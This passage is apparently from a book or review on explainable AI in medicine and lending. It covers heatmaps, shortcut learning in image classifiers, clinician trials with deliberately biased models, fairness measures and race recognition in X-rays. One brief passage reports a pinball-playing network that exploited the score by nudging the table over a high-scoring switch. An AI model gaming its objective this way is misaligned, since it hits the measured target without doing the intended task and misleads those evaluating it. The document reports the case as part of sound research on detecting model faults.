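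Unusual pictures can separate image quality from how real a picture looks, but someone may have to make them. A sharp, well-lit portrait of a person with six fingers looks fake despite its high quality, and a faded, blurry holiday snapshot looks real despite its low quality. An investigator could add a sixth finger to one copy of a portrait, leave another copy unchanged, and show both to people and to the model. If the extra finger lowered people's ratings but not the model's, the model would not be using that cue as people do, even if its heatmap covered the hand. If both ratings fell by similar amounts over many such pairs, the investigator would have direct evidence of a shared cue without having to decide which heatmap to believe. A heatmap could still help earlier by suggesting hands as something to test.

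This approach combines the direct queries Bilodeau and colleagues recommend with the independent test Oh requires, and it treats the person and the model alike. It can establish shared cues only for the alterations the investigator tries.

The cues people use are also hard to find. Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that asking people to mark the parts of a picture that look real, or covering parts of it to see whether their ratings change, assumes that the cue is in one place. People's gaze may go to whatever is most conspicuous, whether or not it is the cue. If a picture looks wrong because its shadows fall in inconsistent directions, no single region contains the cue, and the investigator would have to correct the lighting of the whole scene to find out whether people and the model had responded to the same thing.

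## Finding a fault that nobody suspected

An investigator can test a model for a particular fault only after thinking of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images. If someone had warned her, she could pick out some tagged X-rays, see whether the heatmaps highlight the tag, then cover it and rerun the network. Without a warning, she has to notice among thousands of images that something is wrong, and then work out what it is. Anyone who concludes from a few explanations that a model has no faults is assuming that they would have noticed one.

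### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" if it gets the right answers from a cue that its makers did not intend. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse, Hans, that seemed to understand human language. Careful examination showed that he was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and he could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

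A well-known case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older kind of image classifier, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately. The researchers drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the layers to the pixels. The method divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

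The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. Many of the older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. People rarely look through a collection this large, and nobody had noticed the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's response weakened, but the deep network's barely changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

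The heatmaps led to a real discovery here, and the edited photographs confirmed it. It helped that a second model's maps looked quite different and that a caption is obviously not part of a horse. Heatmaps also gave the researchers a lead on a network that had learned to play an Atari pinball game better than people do, because the maps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the network was nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a high-scoring switch. A real pinball machine would soon penalise this nudging.

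The deep network that classified horses properly also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 categories by eye. They found it with a computer program that shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. For the older classifier's horses, the program produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other surroundings of riding, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide pictures. For the deep network's aeroplanes, the heatmaps in one group highlighted the borders of the image. The network accepts only square pictures, so software had padded the photographs at the edges, and around an aeroplane the padding was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

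Sorting makes it practical to survey thousands of heatmaps, though a person still has to judge whether each group reflects a legitimate way of recognising the object. Sorting can also reveal a fault only if the fault leaves a pattern in the maps. Published discoveries cannot show how often inspection fails, because they don't include the faults it missed. The aeroplane case gives some idea, since the people inspecting the maps were experts looking for faults.

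Unsuspected faults are easier to recognise when every input has a name. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables, with no prior selection among them. Closer inspection showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. A doctor knows at once that the visit does not cause the death, and that the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. With an X-ray model, whose inputs are pixels, the doctor has to work out what a highlighted patch represents.

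### A dataset that gave grounds for suspicion

Oh and Jin's example of networks that relied on the letters marking left and right comes from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). The researchers had reason to suspect a problem before they drew any heatmaps. They were copying other teams' method of building COVID-19 detectors, which took positive and negative X-rays from different places. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues could see that the networks might use such differences instead of signs of disease, but not which ones they would use.

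The networks' poor results at other hospitals were consistent with cheating, but they could have had other causes. The researchers tried simpler networks in case the originals were too complex, but these did no better. The positive cases at the other hospitals might also have shown fewer signs of disease, because they had been identified by a laboratory test rather than an X-ray. When the researchers counted a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in the image, the gap in performance remained.

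Saliency maps then suggested what the networks might be using. Besides the lungs and the letters, the maps highlighted arrows drawn on the images, the image edges, the shoulders, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19. For further clues, DeGrave and colleagues trained *generative adversarial networks* to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often also had different letters, annotations and borders. The original classifiers reliably changed their diagnosis when given the redrawn images, so the redrawing had altered most of what they relied on.

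The researchers tested specific suggestions by editing X-rays. They compared swapping letters with swapping random patches and found that the letters mattered. When they moved the collarbone region up to the top border of an image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, which suggests that the networks were also using the patient's position.

Networks trained on a second dataset also did well on new images from the same collection and badly on images from elsewhere. This surprised DeGrave and colleagues, who had expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images both came from the region of Valencia in Spain. A test at another hospital could also fail to reveal some shortcuts. In both datasets, patient position differed between positive and negative cases, and networks could recognise a patient's sex. If more men than women in each dataset had the disease, a network could get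 part of its score by recognising men. The researchers concluded that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

DeGrave and colleagues take their findings as a reason to require explanations before a hospital uses a model. Their study supports using heatmaps in an investigation, but it also relied on records of where the data came from, outside tests, redrawn images, controlled edits and knowledge of radiology. A doctor who sees one heatmap beside a diagnosis has almost none of this.

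### Planting a fault on purpose

To measure how often explanations reveal a fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, who had also led the tests with random weights, built such models with colleagues. They used hand X-rays labelled with five stages of bone development, knee X-rays labelled with grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they chose one label and added an artificial signal to its training images. The signal was a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. A network trained on these images could identify the chosen label by its signal.

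The researchers checked that each network had really learned to do this. They took images that had no signal and that the network had not assigned to the chosen label, added the signal, and counted how many the network now assigned to that label. The *spurious score* is this proportion:

$$\mathrm{SC}=\Pr\bigl[\hat y(x^{+})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an image without the signal, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the signal, $\hat y$ is the network's answer and $j$ is the chosen label. Suppose a network assigns 200 hand X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag makes it call 180 of them "pre-puberty", its spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every label and all three signals.

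They tested four kinds of heatmap: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. To compare two maps they used a standard index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. Each measure compares a different pair of maps:

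- **Known signal.** This is the similarity between the defective network's map for a tagged image and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal.** This is the similarity between the defective and the normal network's maps for an image without the tag. A high value is bad, because an investigator who has only untagged images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm.** This is the similarity between the two networks' maps for a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal network would look as if it were relying on the tag.
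- **False alarm against the ideal.** This is the similarity between the normal network's map for a tagged image and the ideal map of the tag alone. A high value is again bad.

For hand X-rays with the tag, the average values were:

| Heatmap method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
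| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The first column shows that the defective network's heatmaps highlight the tag in tagged images, which is encouraging for someone who already suspects it. But the last column shows that the normal network's heatmaps highlight the tag too, even though that network hardly responds to it. For the dog photographs, the normal network's plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than the defective network's did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it, and an investigator still needs to remove the tag and see whether the network's answer changes.

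Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-signal measure that heatmaps do not reveal a fault the investigator hasn't thought of. The score of 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation supports this, since the maps of the defective and the normal network were nearly alike. The other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so their maps did differ between the two networks. But the scores don't measure whether anyone could recognise the difference as a sign of a fault. The difference may not help the engineer, who has no normal twin to compare her network with. Even if she had one, separately trained networks can have quite different heatmaps without either being defective, as the study of electrocardiograms found.

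### Faults without a location

Blur was harder to detect in heatmaps than a tag, even for someone who suspected it. Across the three collections, the heatmaps' similarity to an ideal map of the blurred region was between 0.13 and 0.35. A tag is a small object with a clear outline, but blur affects the whole background, and a heatmap could highlight the background for many reasons. The spurious score, which doesn't require a heatmap, still identified the networks that relied on blur. Anyone who suspects blur can test for it by blurring some backgrounds and rerunning the network.

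Real datasets contain faults like this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small detection models, each built to pick up one kind of shortcut in COVID-19 X-rays. If a detector can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. This method examines the data before anyone needs to explain a model, but it can find only the shortcuts that someone has thought to build a detector for.

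TCAV has the same limitation. For hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues gave it concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When they added the tag or the stripes to the list, TCAV detected that the defective networks relied on them. It did not detect reliance on blur. When they left the artificial signals off the list, the scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between the defective and normal networks. Unlike the heatmaps, TCAV did avoid false alarms.

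A program could propose the concepts instead. The researchers tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. It separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, revealed the signals if the investigator chose a test image that contained one. Training images with the same signal then filled the top of the ranking. But the defective networks did better than normal ones on a common check of such rankings, which measures whether the top images share the test image's label. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this check can give false confidence in a faulty model.

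### Two hundred people assess a dog classifier

Similarity scores are only a stand-in for what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants had to decide whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

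| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among participants who did not know about the signals, no type of explanation led people to reject the defective model. Their median rating for it was 3 with each type, compared with 4 in the control group, which saw only predictions. Adebayo and colleagues therefore call the explanations ineffective for finding unknown faults. That is a little too harsh on the heatmaps and TCAV scores. Participants who saw these gave the defective model 3 and the normal one 4, while the control group gave both models 4. These explanations seem to have raised some doubt, though not enough for participants to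 reject the defective model. Influential images did not help participants tell the models apart.

Warning people about the signals helped only those who saw TCAV scores, who gave the defective model a median rating of 2. TCAV scores each named concept, which presumably suits someone who knows what to look for. People who saw heatmaps gave the defective model a 3 and the normal one a 4, with or without the warning. Those who got the warning but no explanation gave the defective model a 4 and the normal one a 3.

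### Is the information in the heatmap after all?

An explanation may contain evidence of a fault that people fail to see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' measures can't detect such evidence. They built an artificial "ideal" explanation method whose heatmaps highlighted a planted stripe whenever it was present. If an image had the label that went with the stripe but no stripe, the heatmap highlighted the place where the stripe would have been. On the unknown-signal measure, this method scored 0.991 and a method that produced pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished them. The measure also uses different units for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, so it can't show which type of explanation is better.

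Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human inspector with a classifier. For each type of fault, they trained 100 defective networks and 100 normal ones to recognise simple shapes. Using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, they trained the classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a defective or a normal network. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

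On one collection of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified the source of Integrated Gradients heatmaps with an accuracy between 0.99 and 1. It did about as well on images that had no planted signal and belonged to unrelated labels, where the heatmaps show nothing that a person would recognise as a fault. On a simpler collection of flat shapes, its accuracy with heatmaps was between 0.72 and 0.83, and fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on images of unrelated labels without the signal. With rankings of influential training examples, the classifier did slightly better than with heatmaps on the flat shapes but clearly worse on the three-dimensional ones. It did worst with concept-based explanations in most tests, though still better than chance.

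The paper's title claims that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown faults, but the experiments show only that a fault can leave traces throughout a network's heatmaps, even where people see nothing wrong. The classifier learned from 140 networks that an expert had already sorted into defective and normal, and all the defective ones had the same fault. The engineer with the knee X-rays has no such collection, and if she could make one she would already know about the tag. It would be more useful to train the classifier on many kinds of fault and then test it on a new kind. Real medical images might also be harder than simple shapes.

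### Clinicians and a model that recognised old age

The engineer's explanations may not show the fault clearly, but a clinician can miss a fault even when the explanation does show it. In a 2023 trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without help and then six with predictions from an AI model. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps that explained the predictions.

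In three of the six cases, the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that was trained to recognise age and gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps accurately highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, outside the lungs. Pneumonia would not be there, so a clinician who understood the heatmaps could have seen that the model was not detecting pneumonia.

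| Help from the AI model | Change in accuracy from 73% without help |
|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions reduced accuracy to about 62%, and adding heatmaps raised it to only about 64%. The improvement was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a benefit. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions. The heatmaps' added benefit with the ordinary model was also small enough to be due to chance.

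These results matter for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. To reject the biased prediction, they would have to notice that the highlighted areas were outside the lungs, recognize this as a fault in the model rather than the heatmap, and trust their own diagnosis. Most clinicians have no training in this. The participants were also judging written cases in a survey, whereas clinicians on a busy ward would have less time to think about a heatmap, though they could also examine the patient.

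### How explanations change people's decisions

Most research on doctors and explanations doesn't test whether doctors can detect a faulty model. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases for studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. At the last stage they excluded 90 papers because no health professional had helped evaluate the explanations, which left 51 studies. They call this evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

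Within these limits, the type of explanation appears to matter. Heatmaps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or similar cases improved both decisions and opinions. We would expect the heatmap result if clinicians judge heatmaps by how plausible they look.

An explanation is most useful to a doctor when it gives her a reason to reject bad advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested heatmaps, written explanations and combinations of the two as aids to clinical decisions. The explanations improved performance when their quality matched the correctness of the advice, and reduced it otherwise. A sensible-looking explanation of a wrong diagnosis is therefore harmful, because it removes a warning sign. A defective model can easily produce this combination. If it relies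 partly on the lungs and partly on a hospital's letters, a heatmap that shows only the lungs looks reassuring even when the letters determined the diagnosis.

Studies from 2026 have found similar effects with written explanations from language models. Cohen, Feng and Bloch gave people visual puzzles and logic problems from a law-school admission test, and revealed the AI's answer and its explanation in stages to separate their effects. In the visual puzzles, the explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than the AI's answer alone did, and made it harder for them to recover from the AI's mistakes. Showing the probability the AI assigned to its answer worked better. In the logic problems, however, people were most accurate and corrected the most AI mistakes when they saw the AI's explanations, which did better than explanations written by experts. This may be because readers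 can check a written logical argument line by line, but have to compare a description of a visual pattern with the picture.

Other research suggests the same risk. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a study in which written explanations reduced "productive overrides", cases where people correctly reject a flawed recommendation. The researchers found that people treated persuasive text as a substitute for checking. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* with primary care physicians and laypeople, in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

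Explanations can also make people more careful. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people ignore explanations because checking them takes too much effort for too little benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how they tested this with online workers and identified conditions in which explanations reduce overreliance. This fits the results for logic problems and suggests that designers should ask how easily users can verify an explanation, as well as how much they like it.

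### The defence of explanations in medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that explanations may fail to reveal spurious correlations. It argues that critics have wrongly expected one tool to solve every problem with black-box models, and that explanations can improve medical decisions without exposing every fault. Its main evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Those who saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

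This experiment gave clinicians a different problem from the JAMA trial, which is why the results seem to conflict. Here, the heatmap shows a radiologist where to check. She can look at that patch of the X-ray and decide whether it contains a lesion without knowing how the model works. In the JAMA trial, clinicians had to recognise from the heatmap that the model was answering the wrong question. An explanation can help people catch individual mistakes without helping them find a common cause behind many answers. Spurious signals make that cause even harder to find, because most of the answers they produce may be correct. As long as the hospital's tag correlates with arthritis, a radiologist who checks each diagnosis will find little to overrule.

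Hatherley and colleagues also cite research in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, which would give doctors some practical understanding of the model. But in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often little better than guessing for this purpose. The benefit probably depends on the method and the model.

Hatherley and colleagues answer the charge that explanations cause overconfidence by arguing that doctors' explanations do too, and that medicine relies on them anyway. But hospitals do not rely on those explanations alone, and for AI, Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining heatmaps with other information. This includes "institutional explanations", which cover how the developer designed the system and tried to avoid bias, as well as details of the training data, the model's reliability and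 the cases it handles badly. The COVID-19 study supports this recommendation particularly well, because information about the training data first led DeGrave and colleagues to suspect a fault. They, too, call for routine reporting of how hospitals collect and process images.

### People who would rather not know

Finding a fault also requires someone who wants to look for it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as lenders who could use an AI's predictions of default. Some explanations plainly showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. Advocates of explanations hope people will act on faults in this way.

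When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, however, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This fits wilful ignorance, since they could profit from the biased predictions without facing the bias. They avoided explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations would have added to their private information and made their decisions more accurate. If a bank pays loan officers according to repayments and lets them choose whether to ask for explanations, it may therefore never learn of a bias that the explanations could have revealed.

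## What it takes to rule out error and bias

A reviewer who has read a model's explanations for 50 loan applications knows something about those 50 decisions. To conclude that the model is sound, she has to assume that it decides the same way in the thousands of cases she hasn't seen. That assumption is the third premise of the argument from explanation to human likeness. No number of good explanations can prove that a model has no fault, although a single case can be enough to prove that it has one. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from signs of old age, as one did in the JAMA trial, is faulty even if its heatmaps for other patients look sensible.

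### Wrong answers and unequal answers

A model makes an *error* when its output is wrong about the case, for example when it reports a healthy chest for a patient with a collapsed lung. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* uses *bias* to mean a difference in performance between groups, such as less accurate diagnosis for Black patients than for white ones. Many people also call a decision biased if it depends on a protected attribute such as race or sex.

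A model can have one of these kinds of bias without the other. Suppose a disease releases a protein into the blood, and releases less of it in women than in men. A model that reports the disease when the protein is above a fixed level will miss a larger share of sick women than of sick men, even though it doesn't use sex. The hospital can make the miss rates equal by setting a lower cut-off for women, but the model then has to use sex.

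Even unequal performance has several definitions. *Statistical parity* requires the model to give a positive answer equally often in each group. *Equalised odds* requires this separately among people who have the condition and people who don't:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid A=a,\,Y=y]=\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid A=b,\,Y=y]\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the model's answer, $Y$ is the truth, and $a$ and $b$ are two groups.

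A model usually can't meet every definition of fairness at once. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would default. In both groups, the model wrongly approves 20% of the defaulters and wrongly refuses 20% of the reliable borrowers, so it satisfies equalised odds. It refuses 40 defaulters and 10 reliable borrowers in the first group, and 16 of each in the second. The refusal rates are therefore 50% and 32%, which violates statistical parity. A refusal is right 80% of the time in the first group but only 50% of the time in the second. Anyone who says a model is free of bias has to say which of these measures they mean.

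A model can also meet such standards and still treat people differently. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises debt more heavily for one and rewards income more generously for the other. The paper calls this *procedural bias*, and an audit that checked only outcomes would miss it.

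### Why a zero for race does not clear a model

Lenders often leave race out of a model's inputs. If an auditor adds race to the list of features and computes its attribution by changing the inputs one at a time, the score will always be zero, because the model doesn't take race as an input. That score doesn't show whether the model relies on *proxies*, which are features that carry information about a protected attribute.

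Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two postcodes. In the north, 800 applicants are Black and 200 are white; in the south, the numbers are reversed. The lender's model approves 40% of each racial group in the north and 70% in the south. It therefore approves 320 + 140 = 460 of the 1,000 Black applicants and 80 + 560 = 640 of the 1,000 white ones, even though the attribution for race is zero in all 2,000 cases.

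The version of SHAP that fills in unknown features from similar cases can give race a nonzero score here, because race is correlated with postcode. But it could do the same if postcode were a legitimate guide to repayment, so the score would show a correlation but not whether the model discriminates. To find out, the lender would have to compare approval rates between racial groups among people who would have repaid, and check whether postcode predicts repayment within each group.

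A model can also disadvantage a group because of what its developers trained it to predict. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a widely used program that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's healthcare as a stand-in for how ill the patient was, and the program underestimated the needs of Black patients. Replacing that measure substantially increased the proportion of Black patients selected. A list of feature scores could have described the cost predictions perfectly without revealing that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

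### A signal that radiologists cannot see

An auditor can spot a proxy such as "postcode" in a list of inputs, but in a medical image the proxy may be something no expert can recognise. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from an image.

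The researchers measured accuracy with the *AUC*, which for Black patients is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Images | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the training collection | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other collections | 0.96–0.98 |
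| Chest CT scans from the training collection | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scans from other collections | 0.87–0.90 |
| X-rays of the neck | 0.92 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density with 0.54. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65 at most, far below the networks. Bone is denser on average in Black patients, so they clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove that information, but the AUC stayed at 0.94 or above. Disease may have contributed, since a network trained on data with equal rates of disease across the groups reached only 0.75.

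Damaging the images did not remove the signal either. The AUC was still above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and the networks did better than chance even at 4 by 4. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When the researchers filtered out the coarse structure and kept only fine texture, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could no longer identify as X-rays.

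The researchers also couldn't trace the information about race to one part of the image. They divided the X-rays into nine squares and found that removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, a network could do almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. A heatmap that highlights the lungs therefore can't rule out the use of race, because the same pixels may carry information about both race and disease.

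Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to recognise race and showed that a diagnostic model could easily learn to use race without anyone seeing it in the images. They also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different races, but their experiments do not show this, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities in diagnosis.

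### Is it race, or something that goes with it?

A network might predict race from other differences between the patients in a dataset. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), using more than 500,000 ultrasound videos of the heart from two US medical centres. Networks trained at one centre and tested at the other predicted sex well (AUC 0.85) but race only modestly (AUC 0.63 to 0.71).

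Duffy and colleagues then changed who was in the training data. At a "sex bias" of 80%, for example, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. A network could then predict race fairly well by recognising sex. As they varied the imbalance in sex or age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Varying the racial balance hardly affected the prediction of sex or age.

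This shows that a network can appear to recognise race when it is recognising something else. It is less clear how much this happens in ordinary data. When Duffy and colleagues matched the sexes in one centre's data, the AUC fell only from 0.59 to 0.57. A list of patients' other illnesses, without any video, gave 0.62, so illness could explain much of the weak result. But the X-ray networks scored above 0.95, far higher than age, sex, disease and body build did together. Duffy and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to other kinds of image.

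Later studies look for differences in how hospitals take the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that correcting for such differences also reduces underdiagnosis bias. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) extends the confounder argument to chest X-rays. *RadDiff* (2026) compares X-rays that a network had confidently labelled as coming from white or Asian patients, and attributes the network's success largely to non-biological confounders. These results weaken any claim that networks have found a biological essence of race. Gichoya and colleagues, who treat race as a social category, did not make that claim. However, a model that uses exposure settings as a proxy for race can still treat patients differently by race.

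### Do diagnostic models use what they can detect?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect three conditions or report no finding. To measure how much demographic information each network held, the researchers froze everything except the last step and retrained that step to predict age, race or sex. They also compared how often the networks wrongly classified sick patients as healthy in different demographic groups. This rate differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups.

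Yang and colleagues found that networks holding more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute they report. They point out that holding information does not prove that a network uses it. But they also trained networks with methods designed to discourage demographic shortcuts, and some of these had much smaller gaps with similar overall accuracy. This is better evidence that the original networks used the information.

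Other researchers find less cause for alarm about race. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), earlier work found that diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. If training on diagnoses adds so little racial information, the models have probably learned racial shortcuts only slightly, if at all. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), an audit of 117 chest X-ray models, attributes the differences to the shared decision threshold, as in the blood test example. A hospital might then reduce these differences by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

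Age is harder to interpret because it often matters medically. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) criticises previous audits for not examining whether a disease prediction uses demographics, and whether that use is a shortcut or reflects shared biology. An enlarged heart is more common in old people, so a model that detects it will respond to some of the same features as a model that estimates age. Removing all information about age could therefore also remove evidence of the disease.

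Attribution maps can help detect bias even if a person can't read them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) builds on a comparison of maps from a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans with maps from models that predict sex or race. The researchers concluded from the overlap that the disease model used demographic shortcuts that were not visible in the scans. This is a good use of explanations, but the investigator has to know which attribute to suspect and have labels for it.

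### How many cases are enough?

Testing decisions directly has the advantage that its uncertainty can be calculated. If a model fails in a proportion $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean.

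| Cases tested without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, after the reviewer has seen 50 good explanations, the model could still be using a bad reason in almost 6% of its decisions, even if every explanation were faithful and she never overlooked a fault.

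An average over everyone can hide a high failure rate in a small group. If the tester records ten yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they are over 65, female or disabled, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups. If the 3,000 cases are spread evenly, each group has about three, and even if the model succeeds in all three, its failure rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 63%. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 1,000 for each group would take about 3 million cases. To be 95% confident about all the groups at once, the tester would need about 10 million. These totals assume an even spread, but real groups differ in size.

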